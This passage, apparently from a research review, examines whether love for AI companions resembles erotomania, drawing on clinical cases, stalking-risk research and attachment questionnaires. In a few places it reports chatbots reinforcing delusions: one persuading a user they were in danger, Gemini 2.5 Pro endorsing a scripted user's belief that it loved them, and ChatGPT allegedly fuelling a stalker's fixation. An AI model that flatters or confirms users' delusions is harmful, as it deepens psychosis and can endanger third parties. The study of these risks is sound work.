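*Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* (Treuer and Incze, 2026) describes the nearest case, a 30-year-old software developer with no psychiatric history who had a first psychotic episode. She was caring for a frequently ill toddler, was under pressure to return to a demanding job and found her husband distant. She began confiding in a chatbot, eventually for several hours a day and often late at night. Its replies came to resemble what she wished her husband would say and, despite her technical background, she concluded that he was secretly writing them. Later she felt that the chatbot knew her thoughts before she typed them. Treuer and Incze, who treated her, diagnosed a paranoid psychosis. She recovered over some weeks with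 antipsychotics, sleep, psychotherapy and less time with the chatbot. She took affectionate text for a hidden message from a man, much as erotomanic patients do with social media posts, but she did not believe that an AI loved her.

Some reviews already use the diagnostic word "erotomanic". Tong, Gong and Yao (2026), in *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, list "erotomanic and attachment delusions" among four themes in reported cases. Their cases come from a compilation of press stories, and their examples are people who fell in love with a chatbot and believed it was their true partner. A newspaper might describe Owen, the widower who loves a ChatGPT persona and knows that it is software, in much the same way. Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026), in *An Echo Chamber of One*, are more careful. One of their three main themes is romantic attachment that the user believes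 the AI shares, and they say that the evidence so far consists of media reports, single cases and early observational data.

### The criteria, applied to a chatbot

Ellis and Mellsop require a delusional conviction of being in amorous communication with another person. The user of a romantic companion really is in amorous communication, at least in the sense that declarations of love pass in both directions. If she takes the companion for a human being, as Felix does, the criterion can apply as written. If she knows it is software but thinks that software can love, a clinician would have the same reasons to worry about her, so it seems too strict to rule out erotomania because there is no other person. Diagnosing her with it would still require broadening the criterion.

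It is harder to decide whether her conviction is delusional. A belief has to survive conflicting evidence to count as a delusion, and the beloved normally provides plenty, as Mrs A did when she hit Mr X. A companion instead provides evidence that supports the belief. The only close precedent is the retired cook, who had messages and a telephone call to support hers. At that stage she was the victim of a deception, and plenty of people fall for romance fraud without being psychotic. The reason to call her belief a delusion is that she kept it after her husband and her doctors had given her the facts. By the same standard, someone who believes a companion's "I love you" in the first week may be naive. Delusion becomes a serious possibility only if she keeps believing it despite good reasons for doubt.

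A companion's user can look for such reasons herself. She can open a conversation without the stored memories, or rewrite the persona's instructions so that it dislikes her, and see whether it still acts devoted. Mr X could not test Mrs A in this way. But the fraud was easier to disprove in one respect, because an investigator could in principle establish that the cook was wrong about who was writing to her. No comparable discovery would show the user that her companion feels nothing.

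The requirements about who loved first and who made the first advance have a different meaning when the partner is an AI. These beliefs were part of the delusion in de Clérambault's patients, but a companion's user may be remembering correctly. Two minutes after Claire Boine installed Replika, it told her that it missed her, and *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) includes a user who developed romantic feelings after a chatbot had produced love letters. Other users wrote the persona themselves and know who started the romance.

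Erotomania's criterion of high rank fits an AI partner poorly because a chatbot has no social position, although some users credit it with superhuman knowledge. The chatbot is certainly unattainable, because it has no body. Taylor and colleagues also require very little previous contact, and someone who has exchanged thousands of messages with the companion does not meet that requirement.

Au Yeung and colleagues report that AI-associated psychosis typically develops gradually from everyday use, which resembles secondary erotomania more than the pure form. Hallucinations are rare in the reported cases, as the criteria require. The object may stay the same only in the user's view, since she may believe she is still talking to the same "Iris" after the company has replaced the underlying model. Nobody has followed such users long enough to say whether the belief is chronic.

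The progression from hope to grudge that de Clérambault described requires a beloved who keeps refusing. A companion that returns the user's affection gives her little cause for resentment until the company alters it or shuts it down. She may then direct her anger at someone other than the companion, as the cook blamed her husband and Mr X at first blamed Mrs B, and that could be the company.

### A refusal as forced silence

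An AI companion may sometimes decline a sexual scene or state that it is a program and has no feelings. Most users will find this annoying or take it as a reminder. But a user who is already certain of the companion's love can explain the refusal as Mr X did when Mrs C turned him down. He believed that she loved him but couldn't say so there because of her co-workers, and a companion's user can likewise suspect that the company's safety team is the obstacle.

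Her explanation is better than his, because companies do train models to avoid certain statements and filter what they produce, and a refusal may arrive in stock wording that sounds nothing like the persona. She is right that the company influenced the reply, but wrong to infer a hidden lover whose true feelings the filter suppresses, because training and instructions produced the tender replies too. If she asks the persona whether someone is silencing it, a sycophantic model may well agree.

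There is little direct evidence that users in love reason this way. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals*, one user believed the chatbot was being "tormented", and the chatbot persuaded the user that they were in danger because they had discovered something others wanted to suppress. The study classed this conversation under AI sentience, with no romantic theme. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) tested models with scripted users, one of whom told Gemini 2.5 Pro that the phrase "here to help" was its way of saying it loved the user back. Gemini went along with this and suggested that its commitment could be seen as a way of saying "I love you". Since researchers wrote the user's lines, the test shows how a model may respond to such a misreading but not how often people make it.

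If some users reason like this, repeating the disclaimer may not change their minds. The cook's doctors made little progress by confronting her with facts alone, but she was only one patient and was also taking medication, so her case is weak evidence for a general rule.

### From make-believe to delusion

People who say "my companion loves me" can be in very different states of mind. In *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?*, Peters (2026) distinguishes ten attitudes that people may have when they claim a chatbot is conscious. He orders them roughly from weak to strong commitment, but warns that they vary along several dimensions that don't always rise together. The examples below adapt his list to love.

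| Attitude | Example |
|---|---|
| Strategic pretence | A company advertises a companion that "cares" and states on another page that it is not sentient. |
| Conformist affirmation | A survey respondent says that the companion loves her because this seems to be the expected answer. |
| Allegiance affirmation | A forum member says it to show loyalty to the other members. |
| Imaginative affirmation | Marta, who plays out a romance with a crime boss, treats it as true within the story. |
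| Acceptance | A user acts as though it were true, in case it is, without judging that it is. |
| In-between belief | A user says it sincerely, but some of her reactions show that she doesn't fully believe it. |
| Unbiased belief | A newcomer infers it from the conversation and gives it up when someone explains how the system works. |
| Biased belief | A lonely user finds reasons to dismiss the explanation because the belief comforts her. |
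| Non-bizarre delusion | A user keeps the belief against overwhelming evidence, and it costs her her marriage. |
| Bizarre delusion | The companion's love belongs to a larger scheme in which it is an all-knowing god. |

The first three attitudes require no private belief. In imaginative affirmation and acceptance, the user gives the idea some role in her thinking but still doesn't judge it to be true. De Ruiter's interviewees, who switched between treating a companion as a someone and a something, may belong with the in-between believers. The cook's experience of the fraud suggests that one person can also move down the table, from a belief that her evidence supported to one that no evidence could change.

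Peters illustrates non-bizarre delusions, whose content is implausible but possible, with a user who is sure that a chatbot is conscious and "loves" them. This classification assumes that a chatbot could be conscious. A psychiatrist who thought this impossible would have to call the same belief bizarre, even if the patient were no more ill. Love also requires more than consciousness, since a conscious chatbot might produce affectionate text without loving anyone.

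Another difficulty is that the DSM definition of delusion, which Peters uses, excludes beliefs that are common in the person's own culture. In a 2026 YouGov poll that Au Yeung and colleagues cite, roughly 10% to 20% of American adults thought that AI systems were already conscious, and a clinician could hardly call all of them delusional. The belief that a particular companion loves a particular user is presumably rarer, but there are communities that share it. If it becomes common, clinicians will have to rely less on what a patient believes and more on whether anything could change the patient's mind and how the belief affects the patient's life.

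## What stalking research says about risk to other people

Two of the erotomania patients frightened the people they were in love with. Mr X threatened Mrs C with a knife, and Mr L went back to his fellow student's campus despite a no-contact order. No comparable set of cases involves love for an AI, so the nearest evidence on danger to other people comes from research on stalkers. Because everyone in these studies was already pursuing somebody, the studies can't show how many attached users will ever target another person. They can help an assessor decide how much to worry about a user who has begun to do so.

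### Five kinds of stalker

*Study of Stalkers* (Mullen, Pathé, Purcell and colleagues, 1999) examined 145 people at a forensic psychiatry clinic in the Australian state of Victoria. Courts, police, doctors and correction services had referred nearly all of them. Each had made at least ten approaches or communications that the victim found unwelcome, over at least four weeks. The stalking lasted a median of 12 months and a maximum of 20 years. Of the stalkers, 58% threatened their victims and 36% attacked them. Most injuries were bruises and grazes, but 14 of the 52 attacks were mainly sexual.

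Mullen and colleagues sorted the stalkers by motive and the situation in which the stalking began. The table also includes assault rates from the group's publications, which Meloy (2002) quotes in *Stalking and Violence*. Some of the remarks on persistence come from *Assessing and Managing the Risks in the Stalking Situation* (2006), a later paper that uses the same types.

| Type (number in 1999) | Motive | Usual mental state | Persistence | Assault rate |
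|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected (52) | Reconciliation or revenge after a relationship ends, or both | Personality disorder; a few have delusions, often of jealousy | Long, though many stop under threat of prosecution | 59% |
| Intimacy seeker (49) | A loving relationship with someone they see as their true love | Erotomanic delusions or a morbid infatuation | Long, sometimes many years | 24% |
| Incompetent suitor (22) | A date or a sexual encounter | Poor social skills, sometimes intellectual disability; no belief that the other person loves them | Short, but they often move on to a new victim | 21% |
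| Resentful (16) | To frighten someone in revenge for a real or supposed injury | Paranoid personality or persecutory delusions | Rarely long | 29% |
| Predatory (6) | To prepare a sexual attack | Mostly paraphilias (atypical sexual interests) | Sometimes long, until an attack or an arrest | 50% |

Intimacy seekers are the stalkers who most resemble a user in love with an AI companion. Of the 49 intimacy seekers, 27 had erotomanic delusions. Another 15 had what Mullen and colleagues call a morbid infatuation. They did not believe that the other person loved them, but they insisted with delusional intensity that their pursuit was legitimate and would succeed. The other seven had personality disorders and were less certain of success. Stalking Risk Profile's *Types of Stalking*, a web page about the typology, attributes this kind of stalking to loneliness and the lack of anyone to confide in.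 It continues because the stalker enjoys feeling closely linked to another person. Court appearances and even prison seldom stop it, since many intimacy seekers see them as something they must endure for true love.

The assault rates come from a small and severe sample. The 1999 study included only six predatory stalkers, so their 50% assault rate represents about three people. Mullen and colleagues think several thousand people in Victoria were probably stalked in those years, so their clinic saw only a small fraction of the stalkers. Once their statistical model accounted for previous convictions, a stalker's type no longer reliably predicted assault. The type may still help explain why someone is stalking and what could make them stop.

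### What predicts violence

In the 1999 study, 25% of the psychotic stalkers attacked their victim, compared with 43% of the others, though both groups were equally likely to make threats. The researchers Churcher and Nesca also note that psychosis may sometimes make stalkers less likely to be violent. In research on violence generally, however, psychosis raises the odds of violence by roughly half.

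*Assessing and Managing the Risks in the Stalking Situation* suggests one explanation, that intimacy seekers with erotomanic delusions are certain the other person loves them and that they will eventually succeed. Another explanation is that stalkers without psychosis are more often former partners, who know where the victim lives and have old quarrels to pursue. The 1999 study cannot distinguish between these explanations because, as Meloy points out, its main model left out both whether the stalker was psychotic and whether the stalker was a former partner.

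Meloy's figures link violence by stalkers to an earlier sexual relationship with the victim. In four studies, between 59% and 89% of stalkers who had been the victim's sexual partner were violent. One of the four examined 59 people charged with stalking and related offences. Knowing only whether there had been a sexual relationship was enough to classify about 90% of those cases correctly as violent or not, counting damage to property as violence. Killings are rare even among former partners. Meloy's highest estimate is one death for every 400 people stalked by a former partner.

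Menzies, Fedoroff and colleagues (1995), in *Prediction of Dangerous Behaviour in Male Erotomania*, looked for predictors of dangerous behaviour in 29 men with erotomania, 13 from the files of two in-patient facilities and 16 from the English-language psychiatric literature. They classed a man in their own sample as dangerous if his delusions had led directly to serious antisocial behaviour. Across all 29 cases, the dangerous men were more likely to have had erotomanic delusions about more than one person and to have a history of serious antisocial behaviour unrelated to the delusions. Together, the two factors identified every dangerous man but wrongly flagged three others, for a weighted accuracy of 88.9%. Mr X, who believed that three women loved him, would have met the first criterion.

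Meloy advises against relying on this study. It combines two dissimilar groups, counts men who had only made threats as dangerous, and tests too many predictors for 29 cases. Its reported accuracy also seems to have been measured on the same men used to derive the rule, which usually makes a rule look more accurate than it will be with new patients.

*Violence in stalking situations*, a larger study by McEwan, Mullen and colleagues (2009), used information on 211 stalkers from a community forensic service. The study was "pseudo-prospective": the researchers worked from existing records but treated the violence as something still to be predicted. They built one model for rejected former partners and another for the other stalkers. Among former partners, the best predictors of violence were previous violence, threats and, surprisingly, having a job. Among the other stalkers, the best predictors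 were being under 30, using drugs or alcohol at the time of the stalking, and previous violence.

The two models had areas under the curve of 0.75 and 0.80. This statistic is the probability that a randomly chosen violent stalker scores higher than a randomly chosen non-violent one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Psychosis and attempts to approach the victim were less useful predictors.

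*Violence among female stalkers* (Strand and McEwan, 2011) compared 71 female and 479 male stalkers from Swedish police files and an Australian clinic, and found that approaches did help to predict violence. For both sexes, the best model combined approaches with threats and a previous intimate relationship, with an area under the curve of 0.80 for women and 0.78 for men. The studies' results may differ because almost everyone at a specialist clinic has already approached the victim, as 86% had in the 1999 study, so an approach does little to distinguish those who will attack. Police files may include more people who kept their distance.

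Strand and McEwan also found similar rates of violence among women (23%) and men (31%); the difference was not statistically significant. This matters for erotomania because psychiatrists seem to see it more often in women, while most of the evidence on stalking comes from men.

### Judging each risk separately

A person may be very likely to continue stalking but very unlikely to attack. An intimacy seeker might write to her doctor every week for ten years without touching him, while an incompetent suitor might give up after two weeks and start following someone else. *Assessing and Managing the Risks in the Stalking Situation* therefore separates the risk of assault from the risk that the stalking will continue or recur, and from the risk of psychological and social damage to the victim, because chronic fear can do serious damage even without an assault.

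The predictors differ as well. Nearly half of stalking episodes last no more than two weeks, but those that last longer usually go on for many months. *A study of the predictors of persistence in stalking situations* (2009) examined 200 stalkers and found that persistence depended strongly on the earlier relationship between stalker and victim. In the only published study of recurrence available in 2006, almost half the stalkers reoffended, most of them within a year. Those with delusional disorder, who have a reputation for persistence, were less likely to reoffend, possibly because they were in treatment or in hospital for part of the follow-up.

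The Stalking Risk Profile, published in 2009, uses structured professional judgement, in which a trained assessor weighs a fixed list of factors without adding up a score. Assessors could in principle use an actuarial tool instead, which derives its estimate from statistics. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *How can police identify the risk of serious harm in stalking situations?* explains that the developers of such tools code possible risk factors and check them against data from people who have committed the crimes in question. Stalking research has few of the long, representative follow-up studies that this would require.

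*The Predictive Validity of the Stalking Risk Profile in Everyday Practice* (2026) describes how assessors use the profile. The assessor first decides which of the five types fits and which risks to judge. If there has been any stalking in the past six months, the assessor judges the risk of persistence. Otherwise, the assessor judges the risk of recurrence, separately for the same victim and for a new one. The assessor also makes separate judgements about violence to the victim and damage to the stalker's own life. The assessor then rates between 32 and 40 factors as present, possibly or partly present, or absent, and judges each risk to be low, moderate or high. Finally, the assessor writes a "formulation" explaining what drives the behaviour and what could make it worse, then plans how to manage the risks.

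Mr L, who kept contacting a fellow student from new Twitter accounts, would probably count as an intimacy seeker. He was still making calls from hospital, so the assessor would judge the risk of persistence. His breach of the no-contact order would raise concern about every risk, and his interest in the associate dean would suggest that he might add victims. Unless he had been violent in the past, the assessor could reasonably rate him high for persistence and lower for violence.

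The 2026 study tested such ratings in ordinary practice. Fifty-one clinicians had assessed 217 people, and the researchers searched police records for up to four years afterwards. About 26% were charged with further stalking or a related pattern of offences. All nine people later charged with violence against the same victim had received a moderate or high rating for violence, but so had about half of the others. Because there were only nine, one or two different ratings would have changed the result considerably. Ratings of persistence did not reliably distinguish people who continued from people who stopped. The clinicians may have acted on their own high ratings and prevented some of the stalking they expected.

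This evidence is thinnest for intimacy seekers, the stalkers who most resemble users in love with a companion. Only 11 of the 217 were intimacy seekers, while 162 were rejected stalkers. *An Examination of Predictive Validity and Change in Risk Factors for Stalking* tested the profile and a similar guide on 86 Canadian forensic psychiatric patients, a more relevant group because few had stalked a former partner. The profile's ratings predicted further stalking of the same victim moderately well, with an area under the curve of 0.72. But researchers untrained in the profile made the ratings from files, without meeting the patients.

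### What transfers to AI partners

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have tested whether any of these findings hold for people in love with an AI. How far an assessor can apply them to a user depends on whether the user is pursuing another person, and why.

Owen, the widower who talks to "Iris" every night, is not pursuing anyone. One stalker in the 1999 study telephoned his victim more than 200 times in 24 hours. If Owen sent Iris 200 messages in a day, his brother might worry about him, but there would be no victim, so the predictors of violence do not apply. The 24% assault rate for intimacy seekers should not be read as the chance that a devoted user will attack someone, because it describes people whom a forensic clinic saw after they had already pursued a human being for weeks or years.

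The research on what stalking does to the stalker may be more relevant to users like Owen. According to the 2006 paper, a pursuit can preoccupy the stalker so completely that it undermines the rest of their life, and the Stalking Risk Profile assesses this damage separately. The same could happen to someone absorbed in a companion, and loneliness might sustain both preoccupations. A companion might also keep some lonely people from pursuing a stranger by giving them the affection they want. Or it might strengthen their expectation that others will return their feelings, though there is no evidence for either effect.

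Felix believes a company is holding his companion captive, so he has someone to blame. Other users might blame an engineer who changed a companion's personality, or a husband who deleted the app. Like a rejected stalker, Felix has lost something. But rejected stalkers pursue the person who left them, and Felix thinks his companion still loves him. He would fit the resentful type better. Stalking Risk Profile describes resentful stalkers as often seeing themselves as victims fighting back against an oppressive person or organisation.

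Resentful stalkers make many threats but seldom attack, and legal action tends to make them feel more aggrieved. Felix is not a former partner of anyone at the company, so the predictors of violence to ask about are those McEwan and colleagues found for stalkers who are not former partners: being under 30, drug or alcohol use, and above all previous violence.

The reassuring finding about psychosis may not apply to Felix. Erotomanic delusions might lower the risk of violence because the patient expects his love to be returned, but according to the 2006 paper, persecutory delusions probably raise the risk in resentful stalkers. Felix has both kinds of belief. If the company shut his companion down, he could lose hope of the relationship and still believe he was being persecuted, much as de Clérambault's patients moved from hope to grudge. Nobody has shown that this happens, but the possibility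 is a reason to plan a shutdown carefully.

Stalkers sometimes attack people who seem to stand in their way. In the 1999 study, 39% threatened someone other than the main victim and 6% assaulted one. Meloy describes Robert Hoskins, who believed that the singer Madonna was his wife and assaulted her security guard while demanding to see her. An AI has no body or home for the user to approach, so the only people within reach may be those who seem to be keeping the AI from the user.

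The company should not assume that a dangerous user will threaten it first. Meloy discusses a study of 83 people who had attacked, killed or come close to attacking an American public figure. Only about one in ten had directly threatened the target or told the police beforehand. But among violent stalkers of private individuals, an average of 82% had made threats. A well-known chief executive may be more like the public figures, and an employee who answers complaints more like the private victims. The husband who deleted the app doesn't fit clearly into either group. He is easy to reach because he lives with the user, but the high rates of violence among former partners come from cases in which the victim was also the person the stalker had loved and lost.

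The stalking findings apply most directly when a user pursues another person and a chatbot encourages it. Suppose Mr L had told a chatbot about each new Twitter account, and it had agreed that the student's silence concealed her love. An assessor could still use the Stalking Risk Profile, because there would be a human victim and a familiar kind of pursuit. How much danger the chatbot would add is unknown.

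The 2006 paper lists isolation as a hazard partly because an isolated stalker has no friends or relatives to tell him that his behaviour is unacceptable. An agreeable chatbot might not tell him either, and it could make him feel that someone has heard his case and taken his side. In the 1999 study, three stalkers persuaded acquaintances to help them, and three hired detective agencies. But an acquaintance may tire of the subject or become alarmed, while a chatbot is available at any hour. An assessor can ask what the chatbot has been telling the stalker, though no research yet shows how much weight to give the answer.

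Encouragement is probably most dangerous when the risk is already high, as with a rejected former partner who has been violent before. Such a person does not have to love the chatbot, or even use it as a companion. According to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026), a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep blocking a man who allegedly used ChatGPT to harass his ex-girlfriend while it fuelled his delusions about her. A company that looked for danger only among users in love with their AI companions could miss a man like this, because he was fixated on his ex-girlfriend rather than the chatbot.

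## Questionnaires that measure one-sided bonds and attachment to AI

Most people who love a chatbot will never come to the attention of a doctor, a court or the police, unlike the patients and stalkers in the clinical literature. Researchers usually study what these people feel with questionnaires, which psychologists had already used with fans of newsreaders and film stars.

Psychologists have used questionnaires to measure parasocial interaction, Horton and Wohl's term for a viewer's feeling of being in conversation with a performer. In *Loneliness, Parasocial Interaction, and Local Television News Viewing*, Rubin, Perse and Powell (1985) surveyed 329 people to examine whether loneliness and purposeful news watching led to parasocial interaction.

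Their Parasocial Interaction Scale has 20 statements, and a later version has 10. Respondents rate each statement from 1 to 5, and a higher total means a stronger bond. Typical statements are that the newsreader makes the viewer feel comfortable, as if they were with a friend, and that the viewer looks forward to the next broadcast. Anyone who is fond of a newsreader could agree with both.

### What makes a questionnaire good

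A questionnaire is reliable if it gives consistent results. One check is whether people answer its items consistently with one another, which researchers usually express as Cronbach's alpha. In its standardised form,

α = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r),

where k is the number of items and r is the average correlation between pairs of items. Values above 0.7 usually count as acceptable. The formula also shows that a scale can reach a high alpha simply by being long. Another check is to give the same people the questionnaire again some weeks later and correlate the two sets of scores. For comparison, *Developing a measure of loneliness* (1978) gives the 20-item UCLA Loneliness Scale an alpha of 0.96 and a correlation of 0.73 over two months.

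A questionnaire has construct validity if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Researchers test this with factor analysis, a statistical method that groups questions whose answers rise and fall together. They also check whether scores correlate with related measures and differ between groups that ought to differ. Critics argue that most of the Parasocial Interaction Scale measures a lasting relationship with the performer rather than a momentary sense of interaction, since viewers can, for example, look forward to a broadcast when they aren't watching television.

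A questionnaire has predictive validity if its scores predict later outcomes. Predictive validity matters most for safety, because companies and clinicians want to know which users will stop sleeping or lose touch with their friends.

### The three levels of celebrity worship

The Celebrity Attitude Scale, developed by the psychologist Lynn McCutcheon and others, covers more intense feelings. Respondents rate 23 statements from 1 to 5, and the statements are grouped into three levels. The ten Entertainment-Social items concern fandom as a pastime to share with friends. The nine Intense-Personal items include often thinking about the celebrity even when one does not want to. The four Borderline-Pathological items include feeling compelled to learn the celebrity's personal habits.

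*Vulnerable Narcissism and Celebrity Worship* explains the absorption-addiction model, the theory behind the levels. In this model, fans begin at the sociable level, and those who are distressed or have a weak sense of self may become absorbed in the celebrity as a way of coping. A few go on to the extreme level. *Celebrity worship and cognitive skills revisited* describes the lowest level as generally benign and notes that most studies have linked the upper two to problematic behaviour.

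Wong, McCutcheon and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting the stalking of celebrities from measures of persistent pursuit and threat*, examined the link with stalking in 596 American students. They reported how often they had done any of 18 things since age 16, such as following a celebrity in public or trespassing on the celebrity's property. The students also judged how appropriate a fan's behaviour was in 11 short scenarios, some about persistent pursuit and others about threats.

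Borderline-Pathological scores correlated at 0.26 with approval of persistent pursuit, at 0.21 with approval of threats and at 0.28 with the students' own reported stalking. They therefore account for about 8% of the variation in reported stalking. Intense-Personal scores correlated slightly more strongly with stalking (0.31). A model combining all of Wong and colleagues' measures explained about 22% of the variation in stalking, and approval of threats was the strongest predictor. Anger and insecure attachment to parents added nothing to the prediction. About 64% of the students reported none of the 18 stalking behaviors.

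These results show that stalking is somewhat more common among intense fans, but not that the scale can predict it, because the students reported their attitudes and past behaviour at the same time. The list of behaviours was also designed for celebrities, who can be visited at a hotel or at home, so the correlations provide little evidence about people in love with software.

Four questions are too few to justify the label "pathological". The subscale's alpha was 0.66 among these students, and *Individual Differences in the Association Between Celebrity Worship and Subjective Well-Being* cites values of 0.62 and 0.64 for a Hungarian translation. These values are low largely because the subscale is so short. By the formula above, the four items correlate at about 0.33 on average, and ten such items would reach an alpha of 0.83.

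The overlap between levels is more worrying. Borderline-Pathological scores correlated at 0.72 with Entertainment-Social scores, or about 0.94 after correcting for the unreliability of both subscales. At least in this sample, the subscales barely distinguished the supposedly benign and pathological levels.

### Scales made for AI

Banks (2026), in *Ghosting the Machine*, objects to calling bonds with chatbots parasocial because chatbots answer their users, which Banks counts as reciprocity whether or not the machine intends anything by it. Banks replies to the objection that users only project feelings onto software by noting that people also project feelings onto their dogs, and nobody calls those relationships parasocial. This argument does not show that users who feel loved are right, but it does identify a practical problem for measurement, because a scale written for television viewers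 has no items on setting boundaries with a partner or repairing trust after a quarrel.

Yang and Oshio (2025), in *Using attachment theory to conceptualize and measure the experiences in human-AI relationships*, started from attachment theory instead. They first asked 56 Chinese users of generative AI whether it served the functions of an attachment figure. Three quarters would count on it for advice, but only 20% wanted to be with it when they were upset. Yang and Oshio counted AI as a safe haven for anyone who answered "yes" to at least one of two questions, which gave 77%. They also report that it was a secure base for 75%, but only 22 and 9 people answered "yes" to the two secure-base questions, so the true figure cannot exceed 55%. The result therefore doesn't resolve Khan and Blagrove's doubts about the secure base.

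The Experiences in Human-AI Relationships Scale (EHARS) has seven statements, rated from 1 to 7. Four measure attachment anxiety, a need for emotional reassurance from the AI ("I often ask AI to show more feeling and affection"). Three measure avoidance ("I prefer not to be too close to AI"). In the main sample of 242 people, alpha was 0.69 for anxiety and 0.79 for avoidance. Among the 108 people who answered again a month later, scores on both subscales correlated at 0.69 with those from the first round, so they are fairly stable.

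The evidence for validity is weaker. Yang and Oshio expected more anxious respondents to have lower self-esteem and to use AI more often. They did have lower self-esteem (a correlation of −0.24), but the correlation with frequency of use was only −0.03. The average anxiety score was 2.26, so most of the sample probably had no strong bond to measure. EHARS also has no item on losing the AI, because Yang and Oshio reasoned that an AI cannot actively abandon anyone, so it does not measure the kind of grief that users felt when Soulmate closed.

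The Human–AI Affective Bonding Inventory (HAABI) has five items on loss. Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding*, built it from interviews with 52 emotionally engaged Chinese users, 35 of whom described their AI as a romantic partner. The researchers sorted 477 interview passages into 48 themes and turned these into 51 statements, often in the users' own language. Two statements were dropped after three experts reviewed the set.

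Chen and colleagues then surveyed 673 Chinese users. They set aside 199 who called their AI a tool or an assistant and split the other 474 into two halves. Factor analysis of one half left 20 statements in four groups of five, and the other half confirmed that structure acceptably well:

- Emotional realism is the sense that the bond is mutual and the AI's care genuine.
- Separation anxiety covers distress at losing the AI or not being recognised by it after an update. Some trials use similar distress as an outcome.
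- Emotional investment means confiding in the AI and comforting it when it seems upset.
- Romantic intimacy includes declarations of love, sexual conversations and fantasies of the AI appearing in real life.

The full scale has an alpha of 0.905, and its four parts range from 0.76 to 0.82. Much of this difference comes from the full scale's greater length, since its items correlate at only about 0.32 on average, similar to the four Borderline-Pathological items. Chen and colleagues questioned each person only once, so nobody knows how stable the scores are over time.

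HAABI totals correlated at 0.54 with attachment anxiety on EHARS. They correlated more strongly with the share of conversation that was emotional (0.44) than with daily time spent with the AI (0.27), as expected of a measure of a bond. Chen and colleagues say that respondents rated the EHARS items from 1 to 5, but they report an average anxiety score of 5.37, so one of these details needs correcting. If only the description of the answer scale is wrong, the correlations are unaffected.

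HAABI scores averaged 2.23 among people who called their AI a tool or assistant and 4.17 among those who called it a friend, partner or relative. This gap is limited evidence that the questionnaire works, because someone who has just called an AI a partner will naturally agree that the bond feels mutual. HAABI can separate people with a bond from people without one, but an average of 4.17 leaves little room at the top of a five-point scale, so it may be poor at separating strong bonds from extreme ones.

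HAABI scores also correlated at 0.53 with "flourishing", but the flourishing items covered only the effects of the AI, such as whether talking to it gave the respondent's life meaning. A user who found no meaning in anything else could strongly agree with that item, so the correlation doesn't show that a stronger bond is good for people.

*Measuring Love Toward AI* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapts a theory of six love styles (passionate, playful, friendly, obsessive, selfless and practical) to relationships with AI. Its 24-item Love Attitudes Scale toward AI has alphas from 0.76 to 0.90. The researchers tested it on 899 people in three Chinese samples, but only 341 had ever had a romantic relationship with an AI, and the rest imagined one. In one sample, people without such experience scored higher on obsessive love than people with it, so the scale may partly measure what people expect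 these relationships to be like. It also defines passionate love by the AI's attractive appearance and leaves out emotional passion, which is odd because many users know their AI partners mainly through text.

Yang and Oshio tested an item about worrying that one might become dependent on AI, and Li and colleagues initially included addictive feelings in their measure of obsessive love. Both teams dropped these items after factor analysis, and the obsessive-love items that remained were all about possessiveness. Factor analysis keeps questions whose answers correlate with the others, so it can remove signs of harm from a scale that measures feeling. The items may have dropped out because feeling and harm are partly separate, but small samples or awkward wording could have produced the same result.

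### Scales of problematic use

Other questionnaires measure problematic use of chatbots, and Vasiliu found at least seven of them. The Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, which has 11 items on preoccupation, loss of control and impaired functioning, is among the better tested. In 1,040 Taiwanese adults, it showed good reliability, including on retesting, and higher scores were associated with depression and longer use. The shorter PUCAI-6 (Problematic Use of Conversational Artificial Intelligence) has one item each on preoccupation, loss of control, escape from bad moods, a growing need for use, discomfort without the chatbot, and conflict or impaired functioning.

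Vasiliu's main objection is that several of these scales are circular, because they borrow their questions from research on smartphone or social media addiction. Researchers who take the signs of addiction as given and ask chatbot users about them will find some "chatbot addicts", whether or not chatbots cause a distinct problem. The scales also don't distinguish between uses of the chatbot. A programmer who cannot work without ChatGPT and someone in love with it might both agree that losing access would make them anxious.

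A rare longitudinal study in Vasiliu's review surveyed 3,843 Chinese adolescents twice, using a five-item dependence scale adapted from smartphone research. Anxiety and depression predicted later AI dependence, but dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression. This is evidence against the idea that a high dependence score predicts worsening mental health, at least in adolescents, few of whom probably had an AI partner.

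No published study appears to have followed people who scored high on HAABI, EHARS or the love scale to see who later came to harm, so the predictive validity of these questionnaires is unknown.

### Two users with the same score

Suppose Owen, the widower who loves "Iris", and Dana, the student who keeps reinstalling her companion, both fill in HAABI and PUCAI-6. Their answers are invented, but the scoring follows the scales, with HAABI answers added up instead of averaged.

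| Measure (possible range) | Owen | Dana |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional realism (5–25) | 20 | 19 |
| Separation anxiety (5–25) | 20 | 22 |
| Emotional investment (5–25) | 21 | 20 |
| Romantic intimacy (5–25) | 19 | 19 |
| **HAABI total (20–100)** | **80** | **80** |
| Loss of control (1–5) | 1 | 5 |
| Conflict or impaired functioning (1–5) | 1 | 5 |
| Other four PUCAI-6 items (4–20) | 14 | 15 |
| **PUCAI-6 total (6–30)** | **16** | **25** |
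| Sleep per night | 7 hours | 4 hours |
| People met socially last week | 5 | 0 |

Dana and Owen both average 4.0 per HAABI item, close to the 4.05 that Chen and colleagues found among users with an emotional bond. Dana scores two points higher on separation anxiety, but that difference is too small to diagnose a problem. Owen has already lost a wife, and he might dread losing Iris just as much.

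PUCAI-6 does separate them by nine points, and eight of those come from two items. Their scores on the other four barely differ, because Owen also thinks about Iris often and feels better after talking to her. The two items that separate them match Yan's definition of dependence as impaired control or damage to a person's life. An assessor who looked only at the total could mistake some of Owen's affection for a symptom.

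Even these two items can't show what caused the damage. Dana may be awake because of the companion, or she may talk to it because she can't sleep. A loneliness scale and a sleep diary, repeated over several months, would help more than a longer list of questions about love. A company would also need to combine the answers with other data from the product.

### What the scales leave out

None of these questionnaires measures delusional conviction. HAABI comes closest, with an item on willingness to believe that the AI has independent consciousness. But that willingness is compatible with make-believe, and no item tests whether the belief withstands contrary evidence, as a delusion must. Chen and colleagues wrote statements that the AI was ultimately just a program, but removed these with all their other reverse-scored items because the reverse-scored items clustered together, apparently due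 to their wording. They leave open whether very high emotional realism reflects healthy immersion or blurred boundaries.

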